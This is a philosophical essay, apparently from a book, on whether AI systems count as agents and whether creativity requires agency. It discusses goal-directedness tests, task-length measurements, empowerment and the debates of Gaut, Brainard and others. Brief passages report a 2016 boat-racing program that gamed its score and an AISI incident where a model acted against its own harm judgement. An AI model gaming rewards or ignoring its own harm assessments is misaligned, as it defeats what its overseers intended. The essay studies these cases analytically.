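In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. In supervised learning, a system adjusts itself to match examples of correct outputs. In reinforcement learning, it tries things and receives a reward, perhaps many steps later. A chess program that learns this way may sacrifice its queen because similar sacrifices have led to wins. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, the value something has because of what it leads to. He thinks systems trained by reinforcement are agents because they have this sensitivity, and that supervised systems are not agents. Dretske's criteria don't separate the two kinds of system, because both learn to respond selectively to their inputs.

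Large language models usually go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict text, which is close to supervised learning, and then developers reward them for outputs such as correct mathematics or working code. Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université describe Butlin's worry that choosing words from a statistical model of human language looks nothing like pursuing a goal. By his criterion, the first stage doesn't produce an agent, but the second might, whether or not anyone later runs the model in a loop with tools.

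The forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that reinforcement learning researchers call whatever they train an "agent", which assumes that these systems are agents. It recommends the neutral word "policy". Both kinds of training work by changing a network's connection strengths, so in principle they could produce two identical networks. Butlin's view seems to imply that only one of them would be an agent. People who think a system's history determines what its states are for can accept this, but anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find it very odd.

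### Testing for a goal

Daniel Dennett's approach requires no knowledge of how a system learned. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by asking what it would be rational for it to do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Nobody needs this stance to predict how a stone will fall, but assuming that a chess program wants to win is a far quicker way to predict its moves than working through its code. Dennett thought that if the strategy works reliably, the thing really does have beliefs and desires. He also thought the patterns the strategy picks out were real, because anyone who ignores them predicts less well.

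The difficulty with a bare language model is deciding which goal to attribute to it. Dung suggests accurate text prediction. More specific goals change with the prompt, since the same model can write as a murderer and then as a nurse. Training with rewards may give it a steadier goal, such as being helpful, but one has to check that this goal persists when circumstances change.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a way to measure this. A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. The researchers therefore tested the necessary abilities separately, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan, and worked out how well each model could do if it used them fully. In outline, the score is:

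goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose the goal is to build a tall tower of blocks. Random choices would produce a tower 10 centimetres high, and the model is able to build one of 20 but builds one of 16. It scores 0.6 because it achieves 6 of the 10 centimetres it could have added to the random result. A much weaker model would score 1 if it built the tallest tower it could. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

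A score below 1 is poor evidence that a system isn't an agent, because people don't fully use their abilities either. The test is more useful for separating goal-directedness from skill, which ordinary benchmarks mix together. But the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) varied the agent's surroundings. Changes that left the task equally difficult made little difference, and the agent coped well with instrumental goals (for example, fetching a key to open a door). But features that looked like goals and were irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. These results suggest that the agent has a real but imperfect disposition to pursue its assigned goal.

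The researchers also used probes, which try to read information about the goal from the network's internal activity. This addresses a common objection to Dennett, that something might behave as if it had a goal when nothing inside it corresponds to one. A successful probe would show that the network contains information about the goal. To show that this information guides the agent, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the behaviour changed.

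In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that it is a mistake to look for agency in the model, because agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social situations. They may well be right about how people come to treat a chatbot as an agent. But their view is harder to apply to a spider that walks across a floor with nobody there to attribute agency to it.

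### Pursuing a goal for hours

Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that engineers use to turn a language model into an agentic system: external memory, planning, checking its own output, tools, and other models to work with. They accept that these additions increase interactional asymmetry, because the system now partly determines what it will respond to next. They still deny that the system is an agent, because none of the additions gives it an identity to maintain or norms of its own.

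*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a case for agency that is closer to Davidson's account. It discusses Smallville, a simulated town created by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, where each character runs on a language model with a written memory. The system records what a character observes, draws conclusions from the record and makes plans based on the character's stored beliefs and desires. So states that work like beliefs and desires together lead to the behaviour they would justify.

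If changing the sentence "I want to give a party" in a character's computer file reliably changes what the character plans and does, the sentence has a large part of a desire's role. A critic can object that the sentence is no more a desire there than in a diary, but a diary doesn't act on its entries. Whether having that part of the role is enough to make the sentence a desire depends on whether a desire must also involve experience, or matter to whoever has it.

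The additions make a clear difference on Dung's five dimensions. In the table, the last column applies his criteria to current agentic systems.

| Dimension | Bare language model | Agentic AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it helps to assume that the model aims to predict text | Higher: it works towards an assigned result and retries after failures |
| Autonomy | Very little: it waits for a prompt | Some: it continues for many steps once started |
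| Efficacy | None: it only produces text for a person to use | Considerable on computers, and less in the physical world |
| Planning | Possible within an answer | Yes, over many dependent steps |
| Acting for reasons | Doubtful | Disputed |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a system's "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, which may be far longer than the system takes. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling about every four months, and that an update in November 2026, which added much longer tasks, found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Kinniment,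 Shetty and colleagues, who carried out the update, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

These systems used to fail at long tasks because small error rates compound over many steps. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, will complete 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, and 200 steps less than 2% of the time. Systems that finish long tasks must therefore make very few mistakes or correct the ones they make.

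Correcting mistakes is good evidence of agency on Dung's account, because a goal-directed system keeps working towards a result when something disturbs it. Such correction also resembles what Frankfurt called guidance. Making fewer mistakes is much weaker evidence. If a system that can't repair its errors improves from 98% to 99% accuracy per step, the longest task it can complete half the time grows from about 34 steps to about 69, but the system is no more of an agent than before.

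On Barandiaran and Almendros's account, being able to complete longer tasks brings a system no closer to agency, because someone still sets the task and nothing happens to the system if it fails. Butlin's criterion would count the performance as evidence of agency only if the system had learned it from the consequences of its outputs, rather than having each step built in by its designers.

Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its systems completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the software that runs finished models. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. These are failures of skill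 or judgement, which a system can have and still act, just as a poor chess player still acts. Overall, the evidence supports minimal agency for current agentic systems, unless one requires an agent's goals to be its own.

### When a model's judgement doesn't govern what it does

Acting for reasons is more demanding. Dung reports that Butlin thinks some systems do this, because they use a model of their environment to look ahead and choose an action based on facts that favour it, given their goals. Dung thinks this shows only a strong form of goal-directedness, without the reflection on one's reasons that his own account includes.

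Language models can discuss reasons fluently, but what they write may have little to do with their behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported such a case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When asked separately, a model often classified a course of action as harmful, but this judgement didn't determine what it did.

The finding shows that a model's answers about right and wrong are poor evidence of which considerations influence its behaviour. It doesn't show that the model never acts for reasons, because people also have reasons when they act against their own judgement. A smoker who thinks she shouldn't light up still does it because she wants a cigarette. The model may likewise have been responding to whatever favoured completing its task.

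The model gave its judgement separately, so the judgement may never have come up while it was working on the task. The smoker, by contrast, usually knows about the conflict, and may hide the packet from herself or try to stop. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour unified in purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. By that standard, a model whose judgement in one setting has no effect in another is less of an agent than its conversation suggests.

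Researchers could test this further by raising an objection during the task and seeing whether the model changes its plan. The model would have to respond to good objections and ignore bad ones, since stopping at any objection would show only that it is easy to interrupt.

### Whose goals are they?

Popa argues that an AI system's goals are always human goals. She imagines software that monitors users' mental health and, in uncertain cases, overestimates the risk of self-harm. The software itself determines which signs to treat as warnings, but its designers decided it should encourage people to seek help. Any goals a system sets for itself are sub-goals of the ones people gave it. An animal's goals, such as survival, don't come from a designer. Popa concludes that AI systems aren't morally responsible, though she allows that they may have a lesser kind of agency.

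Where a goal comes from doesn't settle whether pursuing it counts as acting. A nurse who follows a doctor's instructions is acting, and people get many of their goals from parents, teachers and employers. But the nurse can question whether to keep following the instructions, and she has other aims to weigh against the doctor's, including some that nobody gave her. The worry about AI systems is that they have nothing of their own to weigh against an assigned goal.

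Training can also produce goals that nobody wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The program learned to circle a lagoon and keep hitting the same targets, and it never finished the race. Popa could reply that people had chosen the score as the reward. That choice explains where the behaviour came from, but circling the lagoon wasn't a sub-goal of anything they were trying to achieve. In this sense the goal wasn't theirs, though it may not have been the program's own either.

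*Desire homuncularism* offers one explanation of what is missing. It describes AlphaGo's goal as "thin", like a thermostat's, because its model of the game is complex but its desire to win is simple. A person who wants to win may also want to impress a teacher and dread losing to a brother, and these desires can conflict. Language models can describe all these motives, but that doesn't mean they have them. A richer set of goals would probably make a system's choices look more like its own, but if the same designer supplied the added goals, it isn't obvious that any of them would belong to the system.

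Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, look for goals that can't be traced back to a designer. They imagine questioning The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, which must answer truthfully, and its answers never reach a reason of its own. It painted a portrait in a certain way because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. It read the article because its programmer told it to. The programmer wanted the program to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative.

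Guckelsberger and colleagues address this by starting with something much simpler than a painter. A living thing has to keep acting to stay alive, so some changes are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. They therefore require that a system produce and maintain its own identity, and adjust its behaviour according to how close it is to breaking down. When it meets a new threat, it must sometimes respond in a way that is new and valuable to itself, which they call adaptive creativity.

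A designer still needs something for an artificial system to calculate. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest empowerment, the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry about its later sensor states. In symbols:

empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is the action and *S*′ is the later sensor state. *I* measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the available actions. If each action reliably has one result, empowerment is log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of results the sensors can distinguish.

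Suppose a robot on a grid can try to move north, south, east or west. In an open space, the four actions take it to four different squares, so there are four distinguishable outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. At a dead end, one action moves it back and the other three leave it where it is, so there are two outcomes and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it is walled in on all sides, its empowerment is 0 bits. It is also 0 bits in the open if the floor is so slippery that every action sends the robot to a random square, because its action then makes no difference to where it ends up.

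Empowerment measures how much control a system has over what it will sense next. Guckelsberger and colleagues treat it as a proxy for viability, since a system that can't affect its surroundings can't get energy or avoid damage. The proxy is reasonable, but it doesn't capture purpose. The robot in the open has 2 bits of empowerment whether it is looking for a charging point or has no goal. Pursuing a purpose often means giving up options, as a sculptor does with every cut.

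The problem is clearer with a bare language model. If we count its text as what it senses, each word it writes becomes part of its next input. A model that can choose among 50,000 words therefore has an empowerment of about 15.6 bits at each step, far more than the robot's. This figure does not show whether the model is trying to achieve anything.

A robot programmed to maximise empowerment keeps its options open because its designer thought it should. If it also had to find its own power and repair its own joints, losing control would be bad for the robot itself, and there would be more reason to call keeping control its own goal. But that reason would be what the robot stood to lose, which empowerment doesn't measure.

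## Why do many philosophers say that creativity needs an agent?

Under the agency condition, nothing is creative unless it comes from an agent's intentional action. Berys Gaut is its best-known defender, and Dustin Stokes, Elliot Paul and Lindsay Brainard also accept it. They add it to the standard definition of creativity because pearls and lucky spills would count as creative if newness and value were enough. The argument that present AI systems can't be creative because they don't act, or because they pursue only other people's goals, depends on this condition.

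Pearson and colleagues reject the agency condition and complain that its defenders rely mostly on intuitions about when the word "creative" sounds right. An intuition can be good evidence that a particular thing isn't creative. But defenders must also show that the reason it isn't creative is that no agent intended it, and most of the difficulty is in showing this.

### Spilled paint

Gaut imagines someone who walks through a studio and knocks over some paints. They spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful and original painting. Gaut thinks that this person hasn't been creative, because the painting was pure luck. As an argument for the agency condition, it goes like this:

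1. Someone who makes something new and valuable purely by accident has not been creative.
2. An accident isn't creative because nobody intended the result.
3. So creativity requires intentional action.

Most people accept the first premise, but anyone who holds a strict product-first view has to reject it, because the canvas is just as good however the paint got there. Pearson and colleagues count this against the view.

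The second premise is much less secure. Brainard defends the agency condition, but she supplies a good counterexample to this premise. Her houseplants grow towards the window neither by accident nor by intention. She uses them to warn against inferring that ChatGPT acts intentionally merely because its answers aren't flukes. But if some results are neither accidental nor intended, we can also deny that accidents are creative without saying that creativity requires an intention.

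Gaut's own explanation of the spill is more careful than the second premise. As Alice Helliwell (2026) notes in *Can AI Create with Flair?*, it doesn't mention intention and requires only "a relevant purpose". Gaut also accepts that luck can play a part in creative work if someone uses it skilfully. A painter who knocks over a pot of paint, sees that the splash improves her picture and leaves it there may well be creative.

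### Tuning

A result can be unintended without being an accident, and Langland-Hassan calls one way this happens "tuning." If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the strings don't sound good together by accident. In the same way, he says, training tunes a neural network's millions of connection strengths, and experience and genes have tuned Neil Young to write the songs he writes. A song can come from this tuning without Young trying to produce it, and still not be an accident.

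This seems right about flukes, but nobody calls the guitar creative. Young must have something the guitar lacks, and we can't learn what it is from the comparison.

Pearson and colleagues raise a related objection. A machine might paint one good picture and then break down, or paint the same picture forever. Both machines would express their tuning, but Pearson and colleagues wouldn't call either one creative. They also think Langland-Hassan doesn't explain why people care so much about intentions, or why calling someone creative sounds like praise.

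The machine that repeats itself is a good counterexample. The one that breaks down is less convincing, because it might have gone on to paint other good pictures. Dying after her first painting doesn't make a painter less creative. We may not know from one picture whether its maker was creative, but the maker may still have been creative.

### Creative ability

Pearson and colleagues propose that creativity is an ability. On their account, a creative system has produced at least one new and valuable thing, and this ability caused it to do so. The system's internal organisation would also let it produce more such things, other things being equal, in a goal-directed and non-random way. A monkey that occasionally types a good poem by hitting keys at random doesn't have this ability. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but she did have the ability. She planned the book and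 overcame many obstacles in writing it, so we can infer that she could have written another.

Since nobody can observe this organisation directly, Pearson and colleagues list six kinds of evidence for it, none of which is necessary:

- **Repeated performance.** If a black box kept producing masterpieces, we would call it creative even if it could tell us nothing about them.
- **Controlled unpredictability.** A system that only follows rules will probably start to repeat itself, and a purely random one succeeds only by luck. Language models fall in between, because they choose among likely words with some element of chance.
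- **Intention.** If someone announces what she is going to make and then makes it, she probably didn't do it by luck.
- **Reflective understanding.** She can explain afterwards how and why she made it.
- **Design.** Engineers built the system to produce new and valuable things.
- **Responsiveness.** The system adapts when it meets an obstacle. If a reader tells a language model that its story isn't creative, it can try another approach.

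These kinds of evidence differ in strength. Design seems weak, because engineers often build things that don't work as planned. A language model's explanation of its own work is also weak evidence, as GPT-4's mistake about its rhyme scheme showed. Repeated performance is much stronger evidence, provided somebody has checked that the results aren't copies.

The list treats intention as evidence of creativity. If a friend says she is going to write a comic sonnet and then does, you won't suspect a fluke. But her intention needn't be part of what makes her creative, any more than a swimming certificate is part of being able to swim. Paul and Stokes point out that people who have to justify calling something creative usually talk about how it came about, and especially about the maker's intentions. We would expect this even if intentions were only evidence.

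The account has a problem with causes like the one Davidson raised with his climber. Suppose a painter is so startled by how good her sketch is that she jumps back and knocks over the paints, which spill and make a second lovely picture. Her creative ability helped cause the second picture, but she didn't create it. So the ability has to cause the result in the right way, and nobody has spelled out what the right way is. Defenders of the agency condition have the same problem with intentions, so it gives their view no advantage.

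Pearson and colleagues drop the requirement of conscious intention, but their account keeps some agency because they still want the process to be goal-directed, which is close to minimal agency. That is hard to reconcile with their willingness to call evolution creative, since they also describe it as blind.

### Pearls, trees and diamonds

Gaut also argues from things that nature makes:

1. An oyster can make a beautiful new pearl, a tree an elegant canopy of leaves, and movements of the earth's crust a unique diamond.
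2. The oyster, the tree and the earth's crust are not creative.
3. They are not creative because they are not agents.
4. So creativity requires agency.

Stokes and Paul say the same about snowflakes and sand dunes. In an earlier paper, they claim that it would be nonsense to say "This sunset is creative."

To support the third premise in the case of the tree, Gaut argues that the tree has no beliefs or desires, so it isn't acting and therefore can't be acting creatively. The inference is valid, but to conclude that the tree isn't creative, we must also assume that being creative is always a way of acting, which opponents of the agency condition deny.

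The examples also differ from human creators in several ways besides lacking agency. An oyster doesn't learn to make better pearls or compare one pearl with another, and it will coat the next irritant in much the same way. Any of these facts could explain why we don't call it creative. To show that agency makes the difference, we would need something that learns, varies its work and adapts it to the circumstances, but doesn't act.

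A generative model may be such a thing. Langland-Hassan thinks there is strong initial evidence that it is creative, whether or not it has intentions, while Stokes and Paul think it isn't creative. So the two sides have different intuitions about the case that would best test the agency condition.

Two of Brainard's examples show that agency isn't enough for creativity either. A student who reads her chemistry textbook comes to understand how bonds form, which is new to her and valuable. Someone with a stiff arm stretches it in ways he has never tried until it feels better. Both act intentionally, but neither does anything especially creative. Defenders of the agency condition can accept this, since they claim only that agency is necessary. But they then need another condition to separate creative actions from other intentional ones, and that condition might also be why the oyster isn't creative.

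### Flair

Gaut calls the further ingredient flair. He introduced it to exclude four kinds of case, each lacking a feature that he thinks a creative process must have. Helliwell argues that AI systems can have these features.

| What Gaut wants to exclude | What flair requires | Helliwell's argument for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spilling paint by accident | A relevant purpose | Image generators use some randomness, but training shapes the result |
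| Trying every combination mechanically | Understanding or skill | Some systems learn a special capacity and practise it |
| Painting by numbers | Judgement in applying any rules | Nobody gives a neural network a complete set of rules to follow |
| A chimpanzee that paints until its trainer takes the picture away | An ability to evaluate the work | In some systems, one network scores another's pictures |

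Gaut's borrowed example of mechanical search doesn't fit very well. Charles Goodyear tried to improve raw rubber by mixing it with whatever materials he had. According to the account Gaut cites, he discovered vulcanisation when he dropped one of the mixtures on a hot surface. Helliwell objects that the discovery was partly an accident and that Goodyear's search wasn't systematic. She adds that a systematic search requires some understanding, because the searcher has to know what would count as success.

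In 2010, Gaut gave lack of understanding as his reason for doubting that computers could be creative. He relied on Searle's view that computers can't understand, and he didn't appeal to agency. Helliwell thinks Searle's argument is open to doubt, but she also offers a reply that doesn't depend on refuting it. Gaut sometimes writes "understanding or skill", as if either would do. He describes a skill as an accomplishment that not everybody has and that one can learn and practise. Helliwell argues that some AI systems have skills in this sense.

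Helliwell's reply works only if skill is possible without understanding. She points out that great athletes don't always make great coaches, and that great actors needn't be able to explain their performances. These examples show that skill doesn't require the ability to explain it. But a tennis player who can't describe her backhand still knows when to use it, and Gaut could call that understanding. If understanding is a practical ability of this kind, though, an AI system might have it too. Gaut can exclude AI systems only if understanding requires more than abilities, as Searle believed.

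Helliwell's argument about evaluation is weaker. Her main example is the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator estimates whether each picture could have come from a collection of training images. The generator adjusts its connection strengths according to these estimates, so its pictures become more like the training images.

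This is a kind of evaluation, but it happens during training. Afterwards the generator usually runs alone, so nothing evaluates the picture it is making. Resembling the training images is also a poor test of whether a picture is new. The programming systems in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* fit Gaut's requirement better, because they test and revise their own code before returning it. Gaut may also be unfair to chimpanzees, since Helliwell cites reports of some that refuse to go on painting once a picture is finished.

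She concludes that AI systems can have a form of flair without being full agents. If she is right, flair doesn't support the agency condition, even though Gaut developed the idea of flair as part of a theory of creative agency.

### How much agency?

Helliwell (2025) argues in *Creativity, Agency, and AI* that the reasons philosophers give for including agency in an account of creativity don't require intentional action. A minimal "teleological" agency, which means being directed at a goal, would be enough. This is close to what we have called minimal agency.

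The weaker condition easily excludes the spilled paint, since knocking over the pots wasn't directed at making a picture. It also excludes diamonds and snowflakes. The tree and the oyster are harder to exclude because their activity has a goal of a sort. A tree arguably pursues light, and an oyster coats an irritant with layers of pearl to protect itself.

One way to exclude them is to require that the goal relate to what makes the result valuable. This rules out the oyster, which isn't aiming at beauty. With that addition, a condition that doesn't mention intentions yields the same results as Gaut's view in all these cases. An agentic AI system that revises a poem until it is funny would satisfy the condition. It is less clear whether a bare language model would, because it is hard to say which goals the model has.

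The Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland doesn't think creativity requires consciousness, but he too seems to think it requires some agency. In an interview with Thought Economics, he says that it requires "something like agency", which he explains as doing something deliberately or having a project. Pearson and colleagues, however, list his 2026 paper, "Does artificial creativity require artificial consciousness?", among those that treat AI as creative while granting that it lacks intentional agency.

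These positions are probably compatible. Pearson and colleagues define intentional agency as conscious, so someone who thinks that an unconscious system can be creative rejects their agency condition, but may still accept one that doesn't mention consciousness. McClelland says that defenders of AI creativity lose nothing by denying that agency requires consciousness, but that this leads only to a "dialectical stalemate", because their opponents will insist that agency does require it.

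In the interview, McClelland supports his view with the example of Paul McCartney, who says he woke one morning with the song "Yesterday" in his mind. If the song came to McCartney in his sleep, it is a good example of creativity in which an important part happened unconsciously. But it is an awkward example for the view that creativity is deliberate, since McCartney didn't set out to write a song while he slept. McClelland could reply that McCartney's project was songwriting in general, and that he acted deliberately when he decided to use what he had heard.

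### Praise

In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* (2021), Stokes and Paul describe an artist who makes pictures on request, including a calm still life in blue, and then reveal that the artist is a computer program. They expect readers to still find the pictures arresting or serene, but to hesitate to call the program creative.

In a passage that Langland-Hassan quotes, they explain this hesitation by saying that "creative" is a term of praise:

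1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for what an agent does intentionally.
3. So we can appropriately call someone creative only for what they do intentionally.

The argument uses "praise" to mean both favourable judgement and credit. We call sunsets beautiful and peaches delicious without giving anyone credit. Praise in the sense of credit may require something like intention. The first premise is plausible if praise means a favourable judgement, but the second is plausible only if it means credit. Stokes and Paul therefore have to show that calling something creative always gives credit to whoever or whatever made it.

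Langland-Hassan thinks that creativity doesn't need an agent. On this view, we associate creativity with praise because people naturally praise artists and it makes no sense to praise a fluke, but neither creativity nor praise requires the other. Pearson and colleagues think this dismisses the connection too quickly, because even calling an AI system creative sounds complimentary. They suggest that the word usually expresses approval. We express that approval of people as praise, but we can also approve of a system's ability to produce new and valuable things without thinking that it deserves anything. This explains the complimentary tone without assuming agency. They allow exceptions when creativity serves bad ends, since someone can call a torture device creative without approving of it.

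Even credit may not require intention. In *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen notes that standard theories of responsibility concentrate on moral praise and blame, and emphasise effort, control, the agent's values and her response to reasons. He argues that it can be fitting to admire an artist for a creative achievement that involves none of these. For example, a poet deserves no less credit for a poem that came to her without effort.

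Philosophers disagree about how much intentional control artists have over their work. Kubala (2025) argues in *Aesthetic Reactive Attitudes and Artistic Responsibility* that when we hold artists responsible for what they make, we assess the quality of their aesthetic judgement. On that view, Paul Simon could deserve credit for a line that came to him without effort, because he saw that it was good and kept it.

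Kauppinen's argument weakens the link between credit and intention, but it concerns people. A poet who writes without effort still has a life and a sensibility behind her poem, and perhaps we admire her for those. Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* that machines can have achievements too. He says that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol has the essential features of an achievement set out by the philosopher Gwen Bradford, and that we can attribute it directly to AlphaGo. If Kauppinen is right that lack of effort doesn't disqualify a human achievement, a critic would need some other reason to exclude AlphaGo's.

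### A sonnet about cheese

In May 2023 Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese. It wrote a funny one, which praised cheese as "a treasure not to miss" and gave it a place on a charcuterie board with grapes and crackers. She uses the sonnet to argue from responsibility:

1. We prize something as a creative achievement only if its maker is responsible for it, which takes more than causing it.
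2. A maker is responsible in this way only if the work shows what the maker stands for or, on a stricter standard, only if the maker can appreciate the world as we do.
3. ChatGPT fails both standards.
4. So the sonnet is not a creative achievement of ChatGPT's.

The second premise's standard about what the maker stands for comes from the philosopher Gary Watson, who calls it attributability. If I dance clumsily, I was a clumsy dancer on that occasion. But if what I do comes from my values, it also shows what I am committed to. In Brainard's example, a scientist shows her commitment to understanding nature by thinking up a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is shoddy, we can think less of her as a scientist without blaming her. The cheese sonnet shows no such commitment. Brainard sees no reason to conclude from it that ChatGPT appreciates cheese or has a sense of humour.

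Attributability seems too demanding as a condition on creativity. A copywriter who hates cheese could write the same sonnet for a dairy, and it could be creative without showing what she thinks of cheese. Brainard might reply that it shows how much she cares about a good joke. The question would then be whether an AI system can have a lasting commitment of that kind. A system that rejects five drafts because they aren't funny enough is at least applying a standard, though the standard may have come from its instructions.

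Susan Wolf proposes the stricter standard, which she calls deep responsibility. She suggests that attitudes such as admiration and resentment are appropriate only towards someone who can perceive, understand and appreciate the world as well as we can. She imagines discovering that the painter El Greco had an eye condition that made him insensitive to the elongated style of his portraits. Wolf says he would still have painted them intentionally, but we should no longer judge him by what we see in them.

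This example doesn't support the agency condition, because El Greco acts intentionally with or without the eye condition. The two versions differ in what he is aware of. The example also concerns how we should judge El Greco himself, and his pictures are just as new and haunting in both versions. Wolf's standard may be a good way to decide whom to admire, but it doesn't settle whether a process that fails it could be creative.

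Brainard accepts that AI can be creative in Boden's sense, which requires only new and valuable results. She says she is interested in a richer kind of creativity, the kind we prize in people. That is a reasonable subject, but it makes her first premise fairly easy to accept, since we would expect responsibility to be part of what we prize in human creators. We therefore learn less from her conclusion about whether the sonnet was creative in any other sense.

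### Must a creator be curious?

Brainard also argues that creativity requires curiosity. She starts from Gaut's "ignorance principle", which says that someone who creates something can't know in advance precisely both what she is aiming at and how to achieve it. Brainard illustrates it with two carpenters who build dollhouses. One follows a plan from a library book step by step, and the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes. Only the one who improvises is creative, and she learns something in the process. Brainard then argues, roughly, as follows:

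1. Creative work always yields something of "epistemic value", such as knowledge or understanding.
2. Creativity requires agency.
3. It would be very surprising if that agency had nothing to do with the epistemic value, so the agent must be pursuing it.
4. Being motivated to pursue something of epistemic value is curiosity.
5. So creativity requires curiosity.

Because the second premise is the agency condition, this can't be an independent argument for it.

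The third premise is doubtful too. People often gain things that they weren't pursuing, as when someone cycles to work to save money and gets fit. The example of the two carpenters doesn't support the premise, because the one who improvises also wants to learn something, while the one who follows a plan doesn't. Suppose that a curious carpenter follows the plan because she wants to see how the house will turn out, while a bored one improvises because the library was closed and a customer is waiting. The bored carpenter still seems to be the creative one.

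Brainard could say that the bored carpenter is a little curious whenever she tries a joint to see if it will hold. Brainard does think curiosity is basic and shared by many animals, and she quotes a description of it as looking round the corner for no particular reason. But if curiosity takes so little, it is harder to deny it to an AI system that runs an experiment to find out whether its code works. Brainard denies it because she thinks nothing *matters* to the system, including whether it learns anything. This objection is more serious than the one about the system's lack of intentions, but it raises the separate question of what it takes for something to matter to a system.

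### What has changed since 2023

Brainard limits her claims to the language models that were publicly available in the summer of 2023. One of her reasons for denying them creative agency was that they couldn't criticise their own work as an artist does. She drew on the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, who described artists as accepting or rejecting each new idea in light of what they have already done. Microsoft researchers had reported that GPT-4 had nothing like a scratchpad for intermediate steps and didn't review its answers unless a user asked. Current models work through problems in steps and often correct themselves, so Brainard's reason no longer applies to them, although one can still ask whether such self-correction amounts to reflection.

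She also said that a model won't pursue anything unless someone has told it to. That is still roughly true of overall tasks, which people set for most agentic systems, but the systems now choose many of the intermediate goals. For example, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and came back with a different result about the zeta function, which nobody had asked for.

As further evidence, Brainard quoted ChatGPT's statement that it had no preferences. That was weak evidence even in 2023 because, as Langland-Hassan notes, companies restrict what their chatbots say about their own minds. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, described an aim when someone asked whether it had any.

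Her claims about appreciation and about what matters to a system have held up much better, because making systems more capable does not directly address them. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that agentic systems are creative if we judge by what they produce, though not at the most sophisticated levels, but that they lack key aspects of creativity as a personal and social process. The reservation about sophistication is hard to reconcile with the 3-SAT algorithm, but the point about process could still be right however good the results become.

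### Requirements and preferences

The argument from accident supports a necessary condition weaker than the agency condition. If something is creative, the way its maker works, and not luck, must explain why it is new and valuable. The examples of pearls and trees may also support a further condition, that the process must be directed at something relevant to the result's value. That would make minimal agency necessary, at least for anyone who shares Gaut's intuitions about those cases. Neither argument shows that the maker must have intentions.

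The arguments from praise, responsibility and curiosity are better at explaining what we value in people. We like to know that a poet meant what she wrote, could see what was good about it, and wanted to find something out. Someone can reasonably prefer a friend's clumsy sonnet to a better one from ChatGPT without denying that ChatGPT's is creative.

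## Can evolution or a search program create without intending anything?

Evolution has produced wings, eyes and venom, and scientists generally hold that nothing intended them. If creativity requires intention, evolution isn't creative, however good its results are. Currie and Turner (2023, *Creativity Without Agency*) think we should drop the requirement instead.

Their main example is the ceratopsids, the horned dinosaurs that include *Triceratops*. These animals shared a basic plan, with a horn on the nose, sometimes two more on the brow, and a frill at the back of the skull. *Styracosaurus* had splayed horns, while *Regaliceratops* had stubby ones and a frill like a crown. Palaeontologists still argue about how much protection, display and competition for mates shaped these horns and frills.

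Currie and Turner compare the skulls with Velcro. In 1941 the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral became fascinated by the burrs that clung to his trousers and his dog. About eight years later he had two pieces of cotton, one covered in tiny hooks and the other in tiny hoops, that gripped each other. Currie and Turner find Boden's three kinds of creativity in both cases:

| Kind | Velcro | Evolution |
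|---|---|---|
| Combinational | The idea of a burr, in man-made material | Sex mixes two parents' genes, and a horse and a donkey produce a mule |
| Exploratory | A switch from cotton, which wore out, to nylon | A population varies, and the variants that suit its surroundings spread |
| Transformational | New ways to fasten clothes | Many-celled bodies can grow far larger than one cell and give different cells different jobs |

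Evolution most closely matches exploratory creativity. Biologists often picture evolution as a landscape where each position is a possible body and the height is how well that body would do. Mutation scatters a population around its present position, and selection moves it uphill. If we replace bodies with ideas, the landscape is very like Boden's conceptual space. The match with transformational creativity looks weaker, because changes as large as the origin of many-celled bodies are rare. Currie and Turner reply that such changes are rare in human history too, if we count only inventions like agriculture and printing. If we also count smaller inventions like Velcro, we should count smaller changes in nature, like earthworms altering the soil for everything else that lives there.

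A defender of the agency condition can accept the whole table and say that combining things is creative only when someone does it. Currie and Turner therefore offer a replacement for Gaut's flair, without its purpose and understanding. A process has "evolutionary flair" if it meets four conditions:
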